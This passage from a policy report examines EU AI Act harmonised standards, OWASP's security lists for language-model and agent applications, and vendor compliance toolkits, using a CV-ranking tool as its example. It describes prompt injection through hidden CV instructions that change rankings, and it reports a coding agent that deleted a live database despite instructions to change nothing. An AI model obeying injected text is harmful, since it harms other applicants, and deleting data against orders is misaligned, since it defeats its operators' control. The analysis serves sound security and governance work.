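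The questionnaire could be biased in the other direction, because people who care about inclusiveness are probably more willing to answer it. Respondents also classify themselves. Both methods count each person once, so someone who attends twice a year counts as much as the editor of a standard.

Some national standards bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, which decide how their countries vote. These lists are firmer evidence, though the sample here is only three countries. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry holds more than half the places in France, while civil society holds 4 per cent. Industry also holds more than half in the UK, whose standards body still takes part in the European system, and two of the 89 members there come from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members are from industry.

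A list of JTC 21's members and their employers would settle much of the argument, but the members' platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Participants often know where their colleagues work. However, the code of conduct bars them from passing on what they learn outside the official minutes about who took part or whom they work for, unless the person concerned agrees. Only participants can see the minutes. In January 2025 the European Commission pointed out that anyone interested can apply to take part through their national body and see the documents that way. Anyone who did so would be bound by the same code and could not publish a list of members and their employers without those members' consent.

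### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory formally asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of the working group on quality and risk management. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold these documents. Corporate Europe Observatory had already complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July, arguing that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the court held in *James Elliott*, and that their drafting should therefore be open to the public. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, give the public access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

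The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She observed that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, which she found hard to reconcile with recent case law. She posed 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of members with their affiliations.

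In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission gave two reasons for keeping drafts and minutes secret. First, it argued that they are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the court's ruling on public access did not apply. Second, it said it had to refuse disclosure to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. If the Commission is right, people outside the committee have no legal right to read a standard until the drafters have finished it, and before then they depend on the public enquiry.

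The Commission's second argument was against Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to copy the rules of the Commission's own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, companies that sell AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of its expertise. That is a fair objection to the conflict rule, but not to publishing information about the committee. The rules for expert groups also call for agendas and minutes to appear in a public register, as the European Ombudsman noted in an earlier inquiry. JTC 21 could publish its minutes and its members' employers without excluding anyone. The Commission's only response on publication was that someone would have to assess the impact on CEN-CENELEC's business model. The two bodies' members sell standards, so giving away complete drafts might well reduce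 their sales, but publishing a list of employers seems unlikely to do so.

The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, acknowledges that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee. But transparency remained an open issue. The court had ruled on access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to explore which legal instruments the Commission could use to make the standards bodies more open.

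Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which didn't mention that she had found no maladministration.

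The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission of bad administration, but it does not establish that the committee has a fair balance of members, because she has no authority over private bodies such as CEN. She also cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions. The Commission does have some leverage over CEN and CENELEC, since it helps to fund them and writes the terms of its requests to them.

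### Expertise and first drafts

The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that turning legal duties into technical requirements takes people who know how the technology works, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. The delays lend the first argument some support. Commission officials in Copenhagen blamed them largely on a shortage of technical expertise, and in December 2025 the working group on data quality was still appealing for more contributions. If Microsoft and IBM withdrew their engineers, the standards would probably come later and might well be worse.

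Critics reply that the people who supply the first text strongly influence the result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that work often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Large companies submit their existing internal AI policies, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame". A standard close to a company's existing policy is also cheap for that company to follow. A committee with a deadline will naturally start from whatever text it has, so companies can have this influence without conspiring.

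The best-documented case is the quarrel over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard. A Microsoft employee edited it internationally and also became its editor in JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed hard to make it the quality management standard for the AI Act. Other experts objected to the same mismatch with the Act that the Commission found. JTC 21 eventually agreed to write its own standard, going through the international text line by line and keeping what fitted. CEN and CENELEC later put ISO/IEC 42001 out for adoption as an ordinary European standard, with no presumption of conformity under the Act.

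The companies had the first draft but still lost the dispute, which held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that such delays were deliberate, but they offered no proof, and a long argument over a badly fitting text would take time anyway. The group interviewed just over ten people, several of them anonymously, and it has a clear view on the subject. But its account agrees with the Commission's about the mismatch.

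The mismatch between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act was easier to catch because it was large and the Commission was watching. Smaller choices in the other drafts could more easily go unnoticed. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Company representatives had edited six of the seven international texts with a named editor. Those texts used a definition of risk that would have let companies balance people's rights against opportunity and profit. The expert who sat on both committees said that nobody had challenged the definition until JTC 21 looked at it with a law in mind, and the wider range of people involved there seems to have helped.

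The need for industry expertise depends on the question. An engineer can explain how to measure the gap between a ranking tool's scores for men and for women, and which test data would make the measurement misleading, but has no special authority to say how large a gap an applicant should have to accept. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) questioned standards bodies' expertise and authority, as standard-setters themselves have. Standards bodies also have little past practice to draw on. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

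The planned standard on bias mixes the two kinds of question. In December 2025 ETUC described it as covering, among other things, bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text adds nothing to that wording, a seller whose specification never mentions disabled applicants could argue that its tool's bias against them falls outside the standard. The phrase may have come from a company that wanted a narrow duty or an engineer who wanted something a laboratory could test. The committee's working documents are confidential, so a rejected applicant has no way to find out which.

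## What the first harmonised AI standard requires

JTC 21's first finished standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The standard changes how the seller of the ranking tool has to organise and document its work, but it doesn't appear to set any figure for how accurate or even-handed the tool must be.

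### The public draft and the final text

National standards bodies sell the final text, but anyone can read the full draft of October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) ("prEN" marks a draft). The draft failed its first vote. ETUC reported in February 2026 that too few national members had approved it, both by number and when weighted by population, and that the public enquiry had produced 1,288 comments. A formal vote on the revised text closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

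Some differences between the draft and the final text are known. The draft addressed all organisations that provide AI systems, while the final text is "primarily intended" for those that supply high-risk ones, according to the summary of its scope in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. In the interview *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have*, Willy Tadema, a Dutch government consultant who helps write European AI standards, says a provider's compliance strategy must now settle whether the provider assesses itself or needs a notified body. The draft did not list this among the strategy's elements. The clause that the draft called "Product realization" is now about "AI system realization".

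Her description otherwise matches the draft's basic design. With so many comments, though, individual phrases may well have changed.

### Quality as compliance

In ordinary quality management, the customer's needs largely determine what counts as quality, so a tool that ranks job applicants is good if employers like its shortlists. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC instead defined quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements", and added in a note that this includes the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. This definition helps applicants, because an employer may be happy with a biased tool.

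A company follows the standard to show that it complies with the Act, and the standard requires a system for achieving quality, which it defines as complying with the Act. The definition is less circular than it looks, because it refers to Articles 9 to 15, which have some content of their own. Clause 4.4 requires the provider to choose how to meet each of the requirements in those articles: with a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, some other standard, or its own solution. A provider that chooses either of the last two must document "objective evidence that each and all essential requirements are met".

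That requirement is demanding, and a seller with no evidence about accuracy would fail it. A seller with evidence still has to decide what the evidence must show, because Article 15 only requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The standard therefore leaves the specific criteria to others, who have not yet supplied them for accuracy. The draft does not claim that following the standard creates a presumption that the tool is accurate enough. Such a claim would be circular and harmful, because the standard does not define how accurate is enough.

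### Five clauses applied to the ranking tool

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The Act does not require an outside auditor for hiring tools, but a certifier or a cautious customer might still send one.

The draft has two clauses on risk. Clause 6.1 concerns threats to the management system, such as a shortage of expertise. Clause 8.1 covers risks to people in two sentences. The provider must run a documented risk management system for each AI system, aiming at a high level of protection, and can use the companion standard on risk to do so. These are process requirements, so an auditor would find a procedure and a list of risks with the measures taken to address them.

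A tool that marks down disabled applicants could satisfy clause 8.1 if the seller had recorded the risk, taken some measures and judged the remaining risk acceptable. According to DIN, the German standards body, the draft companion standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Like Article 9, the draft leaves the seller to decide how much risk is acceptable.

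Clause 8.4, on verification and validation, comes closest to an outcome requirement. The provider must write reproducible test procedures and include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. The tool that is 90 per cent accurate for men and 70 per cent for women would fail if the provider's plan allowed a gap of 5 points, but pass if it allowed 25.

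An auditor would see a plan, a limit and a result within the limit. A good auditor could question the limit, because CEN-CENELEC defined validation as checking against requirements that are "adequate for an intended purpose". But the auditor would need an outside reference to call 25 points inadequate, and the draft doesn't supply one.

**Data management.** Clause 8.5 calls for documents and activities. The provider must have procedures for nine named operations, from acquiring data to retaining it, and for any others. The list comes almost word for word from Article 17. The provider must also write down how it plans and prepares data, and how it will destroy or archive data when it retires the system.

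The clause does not require the training data to resemble the people the tool will rank. A seller could carefully label, filter and store twenty years of a prejudiced employer's hiring decisions, and an auditor would find every procedure in place. The companion standard on data contains the measures for representativeness, completeness and correctness.

Clause 9.4, on post-market monitoring, also contains process requirements, but a seller with a bad product would probably find this clause harder to keep satisfying. Monitoring must run from the first sale until the tool is no longer in use. The provider must take an "active and systematic" approach to tracking whether its safeguards work, using indicators and feedback, including from the people affected. If it cannot observe the tool directly, its instructions for use must include any monitoring requirements needed to reduce risk.

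An auditor would see a plan, logs and a complaints procedure. The logs could show that the software keeps ranking female applicants near the bottom, but only if someone has chosen to compare women with men and has the data to do it. Complaints are a weaker signal, because rejected applicants often don't know that software ranked them. The only numerical limits the draft itself sets are deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for critical infrastructure, 10 days after a death and 15 days otherwise.

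Under the clause on fundamental rights consultation, the provider "should consider" consulting interested parties when it first conceives the system and when it validates it, but the clause requires nothing. Annex A describes a sensible procedure in which the provider identifies the groups that the system could harm, gives them enough information, consults them in an accessible way, and tells them the outcome. One suggested purpose of consultation is to define the criteria for acceptable risk, which would give applicants some say over a threshold that the seller otherwise sets alone.

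The draft gives the example of software for managing or recruiting workers, where it calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential". But the example isn't binding, so a seller of hiring software could consult nobody and an auditor would have no failure to record under this clause.

### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA is the table at the back that matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. In the October 2025 draft, it contains these entries:

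- Article 17(1), which requires a quality management system, including all thirteen of its listed elements. For the risk management element, coverage depends on the provider using a system that complies with Article 9.
- Article 72, on post-market monitoring.
- The first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date.
- Article 17(2), which the table marks "Not covered". It requires the quality management system to be proportionate to the provider's size.

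The table omits Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15. The only requirement it covers for the AI system itself is that a current technical file exists. If the final annex is the same, a seller that fully follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its remaining risks are acceptable, that its data are representative or that its tool is accurate enough.

These limits follow from the European Commission's rules. Under the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), a standard that depends on another must not claim to cover the legal requirements that the other one deals with. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, explained in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the drafters of EN 18286 also chose not to make any other standard compulsory, which lets companies use different methods.

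### The unfinished companions

The missing articles belong to other standards. In September 2026, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, listed 18 published standards from JTC 21 and 35 under development. The companions that matter most for the ranking tool had reached these stages:

- **Risk management (prEN 18228).** The Finnish enquiry ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), a notice from Finland's standards body. The German one, on a bilingual version, ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN (2026).
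- **Trustworthiness (prEN 18229).** The first part went to enquiry in May 2026 under the title "Logging", as the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows. In February its title had still included transparency and human oversight. The second part, on accuracy and robustness, was then about to go to the Commission for its check before the enquiry, ETUC reported.
- **Data quality (prEN 18284).** In February the committee was still adjusting this draft and the related one on bias, prEN 18283. It aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, ahead of a public enquiry.

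Until the Commission cites these standards, the seller can have a presumption of conformity for its management system, but it must justify its own methods for nearly everything that affects applicants.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

ISO/IEC 42001 was already available in December 2023, so adopting it would have saved the committee a lot of work. It covers leadership, planning, support, operation, evaluation and improvement. CEN-CENELEC reused parts of it in the draft of EN 18286, including the exact wording on how to document corrective action.

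*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief by researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the mismatch with the Act that the Commission objected to. The brief gives its authors' views, not an official position. International AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects individuals. For example, if rejected applicants never discover that a ranking tool is biased, the bias may pose little risk to the company but a great deal to them.

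The researchers also wanted standards to cover the product as well as the organisation. Tadema points out that the whole clause on AI system realization in EN 18286 corresponds to a single, much narrower subclause in ISO/IEC 42001. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 covers some of the same material, but as controls from which an organisation selects, whereas EN 18286 makes them binding.

Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to choose from a list. The draft EN 18286 removes that choice but still lets the provider set its own test limits, which may matter more to an applicant.

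### The Commission's criteria for harmonised standards

The criteria appear in ETSI's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*, a common form for the European standards bodies and the consultants who assess standards for the Commission. The drafters use it to check their own text first. Among other things, a harmonised standard should:

- leave "no room for arbitrary choices", though it may offer options if a clear, objective and reproducible criterion decides between them;
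- contain reproducible tests that can demonstrate compliance objectively;
- set requirements for the design and properties of the product, not for a company's competence or resources;
- avoid interpreting legal requirements, and avoid repeating them unsuitably.

A management-system standard fits these criteria poorly. The draft of EN 18286 sets requirements for the company, with clauses on resources, staff competence and the duties of top management. It requires the provider's own tests to be reproducible but contains no test of an AI system. Two laboratories might therefore agree on the ranking tool's 20-point gap and still have no common basis for passing or failing it.

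The committee had little choice about this, because Article 17 requires provisions on resources and accountability. The European Commission also asked for a standard on quality management, explicitly allowed "process-based" specifications, and wanted objectively verifiable criteria only "where applicable". The checklist, which has a "not applicable" box for such cases, suits a toy or a machine better than a management system.

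The ban on interpreting the law is a more serious obstacle for the companion standards. If the drafters decided that a 5-point gap is "appropriate" under Article 15, someone could accuse them of interpreting the Act, but if they wrote only that accuracy must be appropriate, they would be repeating it. They could try to specify how a provider must justify its limit, roughly as the Joint Research Centre recommended. Its researchers doubted that a standard could prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, and wanted rules to ensure that whatever the provider selects is "demonstrably appropriate and effective".

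### The case for regulating management

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made the best-known general argument for process requirements in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguished three points at which a regulator can intervene. It can tell companies which technology or methods to use, which works when companies are similar. It can require a result and let companies choose the method, which works when it can measure the result. When companies vary widely and results are hard to measure, the regulator can require each company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep records that an inspector can check.

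High-risk AI fits that description quite well. The Act covers credit scoring and border control as well as hiring, and no single error rate would make sense for all of them. Harm is also hard to observe. Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so it is hard to know how often the ranking tool places a strong applicant below weaker ones. The seller knows its training data and can run experiments that an official can't.

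Requiring a fixed result can also do harm if the measure is poor, because a seller that must pass one published test will tune its tool to that test. If sellers have to look for their own risks instead, they may find some that no committee thought of.

But the argument holds only if someone can tell serious planning from paperwork and companies have a reason to plan seriously. Coglianese and Lazer recognised that when a company's interests diverge from the public's, the regulator has to oversee the planning and check that the company acts on it. The Act lets sellers of hiring tools assess themselves. An authority can demand the file, but it may have no reason to until something has gone wrong.

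### Fairness without an agreed threshold

AI systems pose different risks, so one number will not suit them all. Even for a single kind of tool, a committee has no agreed fairness threshold to write down, because people disagree about what fairness requires.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, the employer wants a shortlist of 90, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are well qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would shortlist those 90 people, which is 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, so it would fail any rule that required equal shortlisting rates. To pass, it would have to shortlist 45 men and 45 women, leaving out at least 15 well-qualified men and including at least 15 women who were not well qualified.

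Which result is fairer depends partly on where the figures of 60 and 30 came from. If they came from performance reviews by managers who undervalued women, the "mistake-free" tool is reproducing the managers' prejudice, and equal rates may be closer to the truth. Engineers can calculate both measures, but they can't calculate which one an employer should use or how large a gap is tolerable, so standard-setters have a good reason not to fix such limits.

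However, if the committee declines to set the limits, the seller sets them under clause 8.4, in a test plan that the draft does not require it to publish. The seller is no better placed than the committee to decide what society should accept, and it has a financial interest in selling the product.

NTA 8047, a Dutch technical agreement rather than a full standard, takes another approach. As Tadema describes it, public bodies must test whether their profiling algorithms put people with a protected characteristic, such as race or nationality, at a particular disadvantage. If an algorithm does, the organisation must conclude that this is discrimination unless it has an objective justification. The testers still have to decide when a difference is large enough to count, but the organisation must then justify the difference and cannot pass simply by having chosen a generous limit. The Dutch government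 plans to test the agreement in pilots.

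## Security top-ten lists for AI applications

The security team at a company buying the ranking tool will probably know the OWASP Top 10, though it may never open EN 18286. OWASP publishes free lists under that name for web software, applications built on language models, and AI agents. Each describes ten kinds of risk and suggests ways to reduce them. None sets a pass mark, although vendors tell customers that their products "cover" the lists.

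### How OWASP compiles the web list

OWASP started its web list in 2003 and published the eighth edition in 2025. Twelve named organisations, most of which sell security testing or related tools, contributed data, as did several anonymous donors. According to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the data came from more than 2.8 million applications.

For each known type of weakness, contributors report to OWASP how many applications they tested and how many had the weakness at least once. An application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. OWASP groups the types into categories, then weighs how common each category is against how easily attackers can exploit it and how much damage they can do, using scores from public vulnerability records. Broken access control ranked first and cryptographic failures fourth, even though testers found cryptographic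 failures in slightly more applications on average (3.80 per cent, compared with 3.73 per cent for broken access control).

The data determines only eight of the ten places, and a survey of practitioners determines the rest, because new kinds of weakness can take years to show up in automated tests and some never will. The survey put failures in logging and alerting on the list. It had 221 respondents, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*.

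### From awareness document to requirement

OWASP calls its web Top 10 a "standard awareness document" and, on the same page, "the reference standard" for web security risks. It has a separate, much longer Application Security Verification Standard for companies that want testable requirements. But OWASP acknowledges that the Top 10 has become a "pseudo standard" that people use as a baseline for compliance, education and vendor tools.

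The OWASP Top 10 came into wide use without a law requiring it. The payment-card industry's security rules pointed developers to OWASP's guidance as an example of good practice, buyers put the Top 10 into tenders and security questionnaires, and makers of scanning tools sorted their reports under its headings. Each step saved someone work. For example, a purchasing officer who can't judge source code can ask whether a product covers ten named risks, and a vendor can use a scanner report arranged under those headings to answer yes. Like other lists that gain their force through contracts, the Top 10 is at most a working definition of compliance between companies.

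The AI lists are moving the same way. The 2026 list for language models has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's, and the security vendor Invicti recommends the list to compliance teams in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The leaders of the list for agents launched it with an "Adoption Challenge" that offers companies recognition and certification. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the challenge in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* but did not say what a company would have to show to get a certificate.

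### The lists for language models and agents

OWASP first published a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs) in 2023. The second edition, *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, came out in November 2024 and the third in August 2026. The second edition dropped model theft and added two entries, and the third kept all ten categories but reordered eight, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

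The separate list for AI agents, which can use tools and act with some independence, dates from December 2025. Several entries concern outsiders who redirect an agent's goals, corrupt its memory, tamper with its components or interfere with messages between agents. Others cover unsafe use of legitimate tools, abuse of identities and permissions, and code that runs when it should not. The remaining three cover failures that spread from one system to others, people who trust an agent too much, and "rogue" agents that act harmfully on their own.

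Security vendors are heavily involved in both lists. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list and led its 2026 edition with Rock Lambros, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, advised readers to keep both roles in mind. When OWASP (2026) announced the new LLM list, it also welcomed four new sponsors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. When OWASP (2025) announced the agentic list, it printed an endorsement from the security firm HUMAN, which named several of the listed threats and then recommended its own product.

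None of this shows that a sponsor paid for an entry. Vendors see many attacks and would be hard to replace as contributors, and the agentic list's reviewers included people from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. But vendors also gain when buyers worry about the risks their products address.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP checked practitioners' votes against recorded incidents for the first time. Lambros and Wilson (2026) describe the method in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. About 29 people scored 20 candidate risks. The team also collected 7,714 incidents, mostly from databases of software vulnerabilities, and used language models to sort the 6,639 that it could label. The vote made up three quarters of the final score and the incidents one quarter. OWASP mentions hundreds of experts in its publicity,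 and they may well have written and reviewed the text, but the decisive vote came from those 29 or so people.

The rankings by votes and by incidents hardly agreed. They scored 0.20 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Prompt injection ranked first by votes but twelfth by incidents, while misinformation ranked thirteenth by votes and second by incidents.

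OWASP explains the first gap by saying that "teams fight injection hard", so few successful attacks reach a public database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if prompt injection rarely did much damage or if victims didn't disclose it. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many attacks companies had faced, which vulnerability databases don't record.

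Lambros and Wilson openly describe problems with the incident data too. One person checked 1,200 incidents by hand, and their first, blind judgement differed from the models' consensus three times out of four. Only about 13 per cent of the incidents that the models filed under vector and embedding weaknesses belonged there. The vote alone determined the position of three of the ten entries. The paper's tests mainly show that using different models to sort the incidents would not have changed the order. They can't show that the voters were right, although the paper calls the expert ranking "robust".

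The data were also insufficient to rank the last four entries. OWASP still numbered them seven to ten, but a vendor that prioritizes number seven over number ten because of the numbering is probably responding to noise in the data.

The published LLM list does not match the ten risks that ranked highest in its vote. Voters placed the poisoning of a model's persistent memory fourth out of 20, and attacks through a common method of connecting models to tools seventh. Neither has its own entry, because the working group kept all six new candidates off the list. Misinformation, thirteenth in the vote, kept its place. The agentic list does cover corrupted memory, but a developer who reads only the LLM list could miss a risk that its voters considered more serious than most of the ten.

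### What "covers the OWASP Top 10" commits a vendor to

Suppose the seller has built its ranking tool on a language model that reads CVs, and claims in its brochure that the tool "covers the OWASP Top 10". A customer would first have to ask which list and edition the seller means, and then what "covers" means, since the seller might have read each entry, run a scanner, installed a safeguard or fixed a fault.

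The table uses the 2026 LLM list, on the assumption that the seller means that one. The last column describes how each entry applies to this tool and is not OWASP's wording.

| Entry | The risk in general terms | What the seller could mean by "covered" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | The model wrongly treats text as an instruction | It has some defences, which fail at an unstated rate |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | It tested whether one employer can see another's applicants |
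| 3. Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | The tool can rank applicants but can't email or reject them |
| 4. Supply chain | An outside model or component is unsafe | It keeps a list of components, some of which may be unsafe |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | It records where its data came from |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Excessive use runs up costs or blocks the service | It limits requests and spending |
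| 7. Misinformation | The model produces false but credible output | It warns recruiters to check the tool's summaries of CVs |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Users can extract the background material the model works from | It keeps no passwords in that material |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | The store that the model searches for information has flaws | It controls access to the store, or the tool has none |
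| 10. Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | It checks the output before passing it on |

A customer could turn some of these items into outcome requirements. For example, the customer could fairly easily confirm that the tool has no access to email, or that it stops at a stated spending limit. For misinformation, the seller's brochure doesn't specify an error rate, so the seller could count a warning label as coverage even if the summaries were often wrong.

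No row concerns whether the tool marks down women or disabled applicants. Lambros and Wilson give a biased hiring tool as an example of an incident that fits none of their 20 candidate entries, and the models put 2,394 of the labelled incidents, more than a third, in that out-of-scope group. Leaving out bias is reasonable for a security list, but a recruiter who reads "covers the OWASP Top 10" on a brochure may not realise that the list excludes bias.

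### Why nobody can finish "addressing" prompt injection

The known remedy for older injection attacks on databases is to send commands and data separately, but language models take in both through the same channel. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told the software security firm ReversingLabs that for this reason "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". Wilson said that prompt injection had seemed largely avoidable with enough care when the list began, but that practitioners now regard it as unavoidable.

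A seller might therefore say it has addressed prompt injection because it added a filter, ran some tests, or limited what the model can do if an injection succeeds. OWASP recommends designing the system assuming that an injection will eventually succeed. This is good advice for an agent that could otherwise delete files, but it helps less with the ranking tool, because the ranking itself does the harm. If an instruction in a CV moves it into the top 5, another applicant drops out, even if the model can only produce the list.

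A more informative claim would give a rate, such as how often hidden instructions in a specified set of test CVs changed the ranking. The seller would also have to repeat the test as attackers found new methods. In the ReversingLabs article, Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objected more broadly to one-off checks. He argued that an agent's behaviour is never quite the same twice, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that companies should focus on noticing failures quickly and correcting their causes.

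### Testing the agentic list against recorded incidents

The agentic list does well on a simple measure of coverage. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events and matched them to the list's entries. All 451 records within the list's scope fitted at least one entry.

Broad categories make complete coverage easier to achieve. The average record fitted 2.14 entries, and the team, whose employer sells agent-security products, assigned many of the matches by rules it had written. The team warns that complete coverage is not independent validation. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give this as an example of a rogue agent, but it also fits tool misuse, which Kumar and colleagues define as unsafe use of a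 legitimate tool within the agent's permissions. The choice of category matters because a developer might respond to a rogue agent by monitoring its behaviour, but to tool misuse by removing the agent's access to live data.

Matching an incident to a list entry afterwards is also much easier than preventing it. To tell whether companies that addressed an entry had fewer incidents, researchers would need to know which safeguards were in place and how they performed. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report how the safeguards performed.

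The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which harmed someone. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a separate collection, where 62 of 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker. Public reports are not a random sample, so these figures can't show how often agents fail, but they do suggest a gap in testing. The agentic list has room for accidents, but most of its entries read like descriptions of attacks. A vendor that tests only against attackers could tick off all ten entries and still miss accidents.

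### The case for a short list

OWASP (2025) presents the agentic list as a clear starting point that condenses a large body of guidance. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, credits the LLM list with turning complex ideas into straightforward advice, but notes that the list is not meant to classify attackers' methods in detail.

A short, free document also reaches people who would never buy a standard such as EN 18286. OWASP reports that the 2026 LLM list had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours. Downloads don't show that anyone changed any code, but a developer who spends an hour with the list and then removes the ranking tool's access to email has improved the tool's security.

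This is a good argument for giving the list to developers, but a much weaker one for a customer to accept "covers the OWASP Top 10" in a contract. A few named tests with stated limits would be easier to enforce.

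## Vendor toolkits and automated compliance services

A customer who wants named tests with stated limits for the ranking tool can get them ready-made from software companies and consultancies, which also offer forms and evidence files. People tend to call all of these toolkits, but they serve three different purposes.

Some toolkits are software libraries that compute metrics. Two free ones, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, can analyse the ranking tool's results to show how it treats different groups. Inspect, also free, is from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It runs tests on language models, including tests for dangerous behaviour, and scores the answers.

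Others are documentation templates. In 2019 Google researchers proposed model cards, short documents that set out a model's intended uses and its measured performance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a form for recording similar information.

The third product is a service that automates much of the work of certification. It connects to a company's systems, collects evidence such as access records and signed policies, sorts it under the clauses of a standard, and prepares the company for an outside auditor. Vanta and Drata built their businesses on security certificates and now also help clients prepare for ISO/IEC 42001. A newer firm, Greenboard, raised $15.5 million in 2026. Its co-founder argued in Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) that software companies need a "sticky product" in a highly regulated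 field. Compliance suits that strategy because clients have to keep replacing outdated evidence.

| Product | What counts as a pass | Who gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics library | A figure on the right side of a limit | The developer can release the product |
| Documentation template | A completed form | The seller can answer customers' questions faster, and a consultant may earn a fee for filling it in |
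| Compliance-automation service | A full evidence file and then a certificate or audit report | The client wins customers who insist on one, the service keeps a subscriber, and the auditor earns a fee |

### How 80 per cent became a default

A developer who runs a fairness library gets a number and must decide whether it is good enough. For hiring tools, the usual test is the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The ratio of the two rates is called the impact ratio, so the minimum is 0.8.

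Two invented employers show how the rule works.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Women selected | 340 of 1,000 (34%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.34 ÷ 0.40 = 0.85 | 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60 |
| Four-fifths rule | Pass | Fail |
| z | About 2.8 | About 0.9 |

The last row measures whether chance could explain the gap. It divides the gap between the two rates by the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce:

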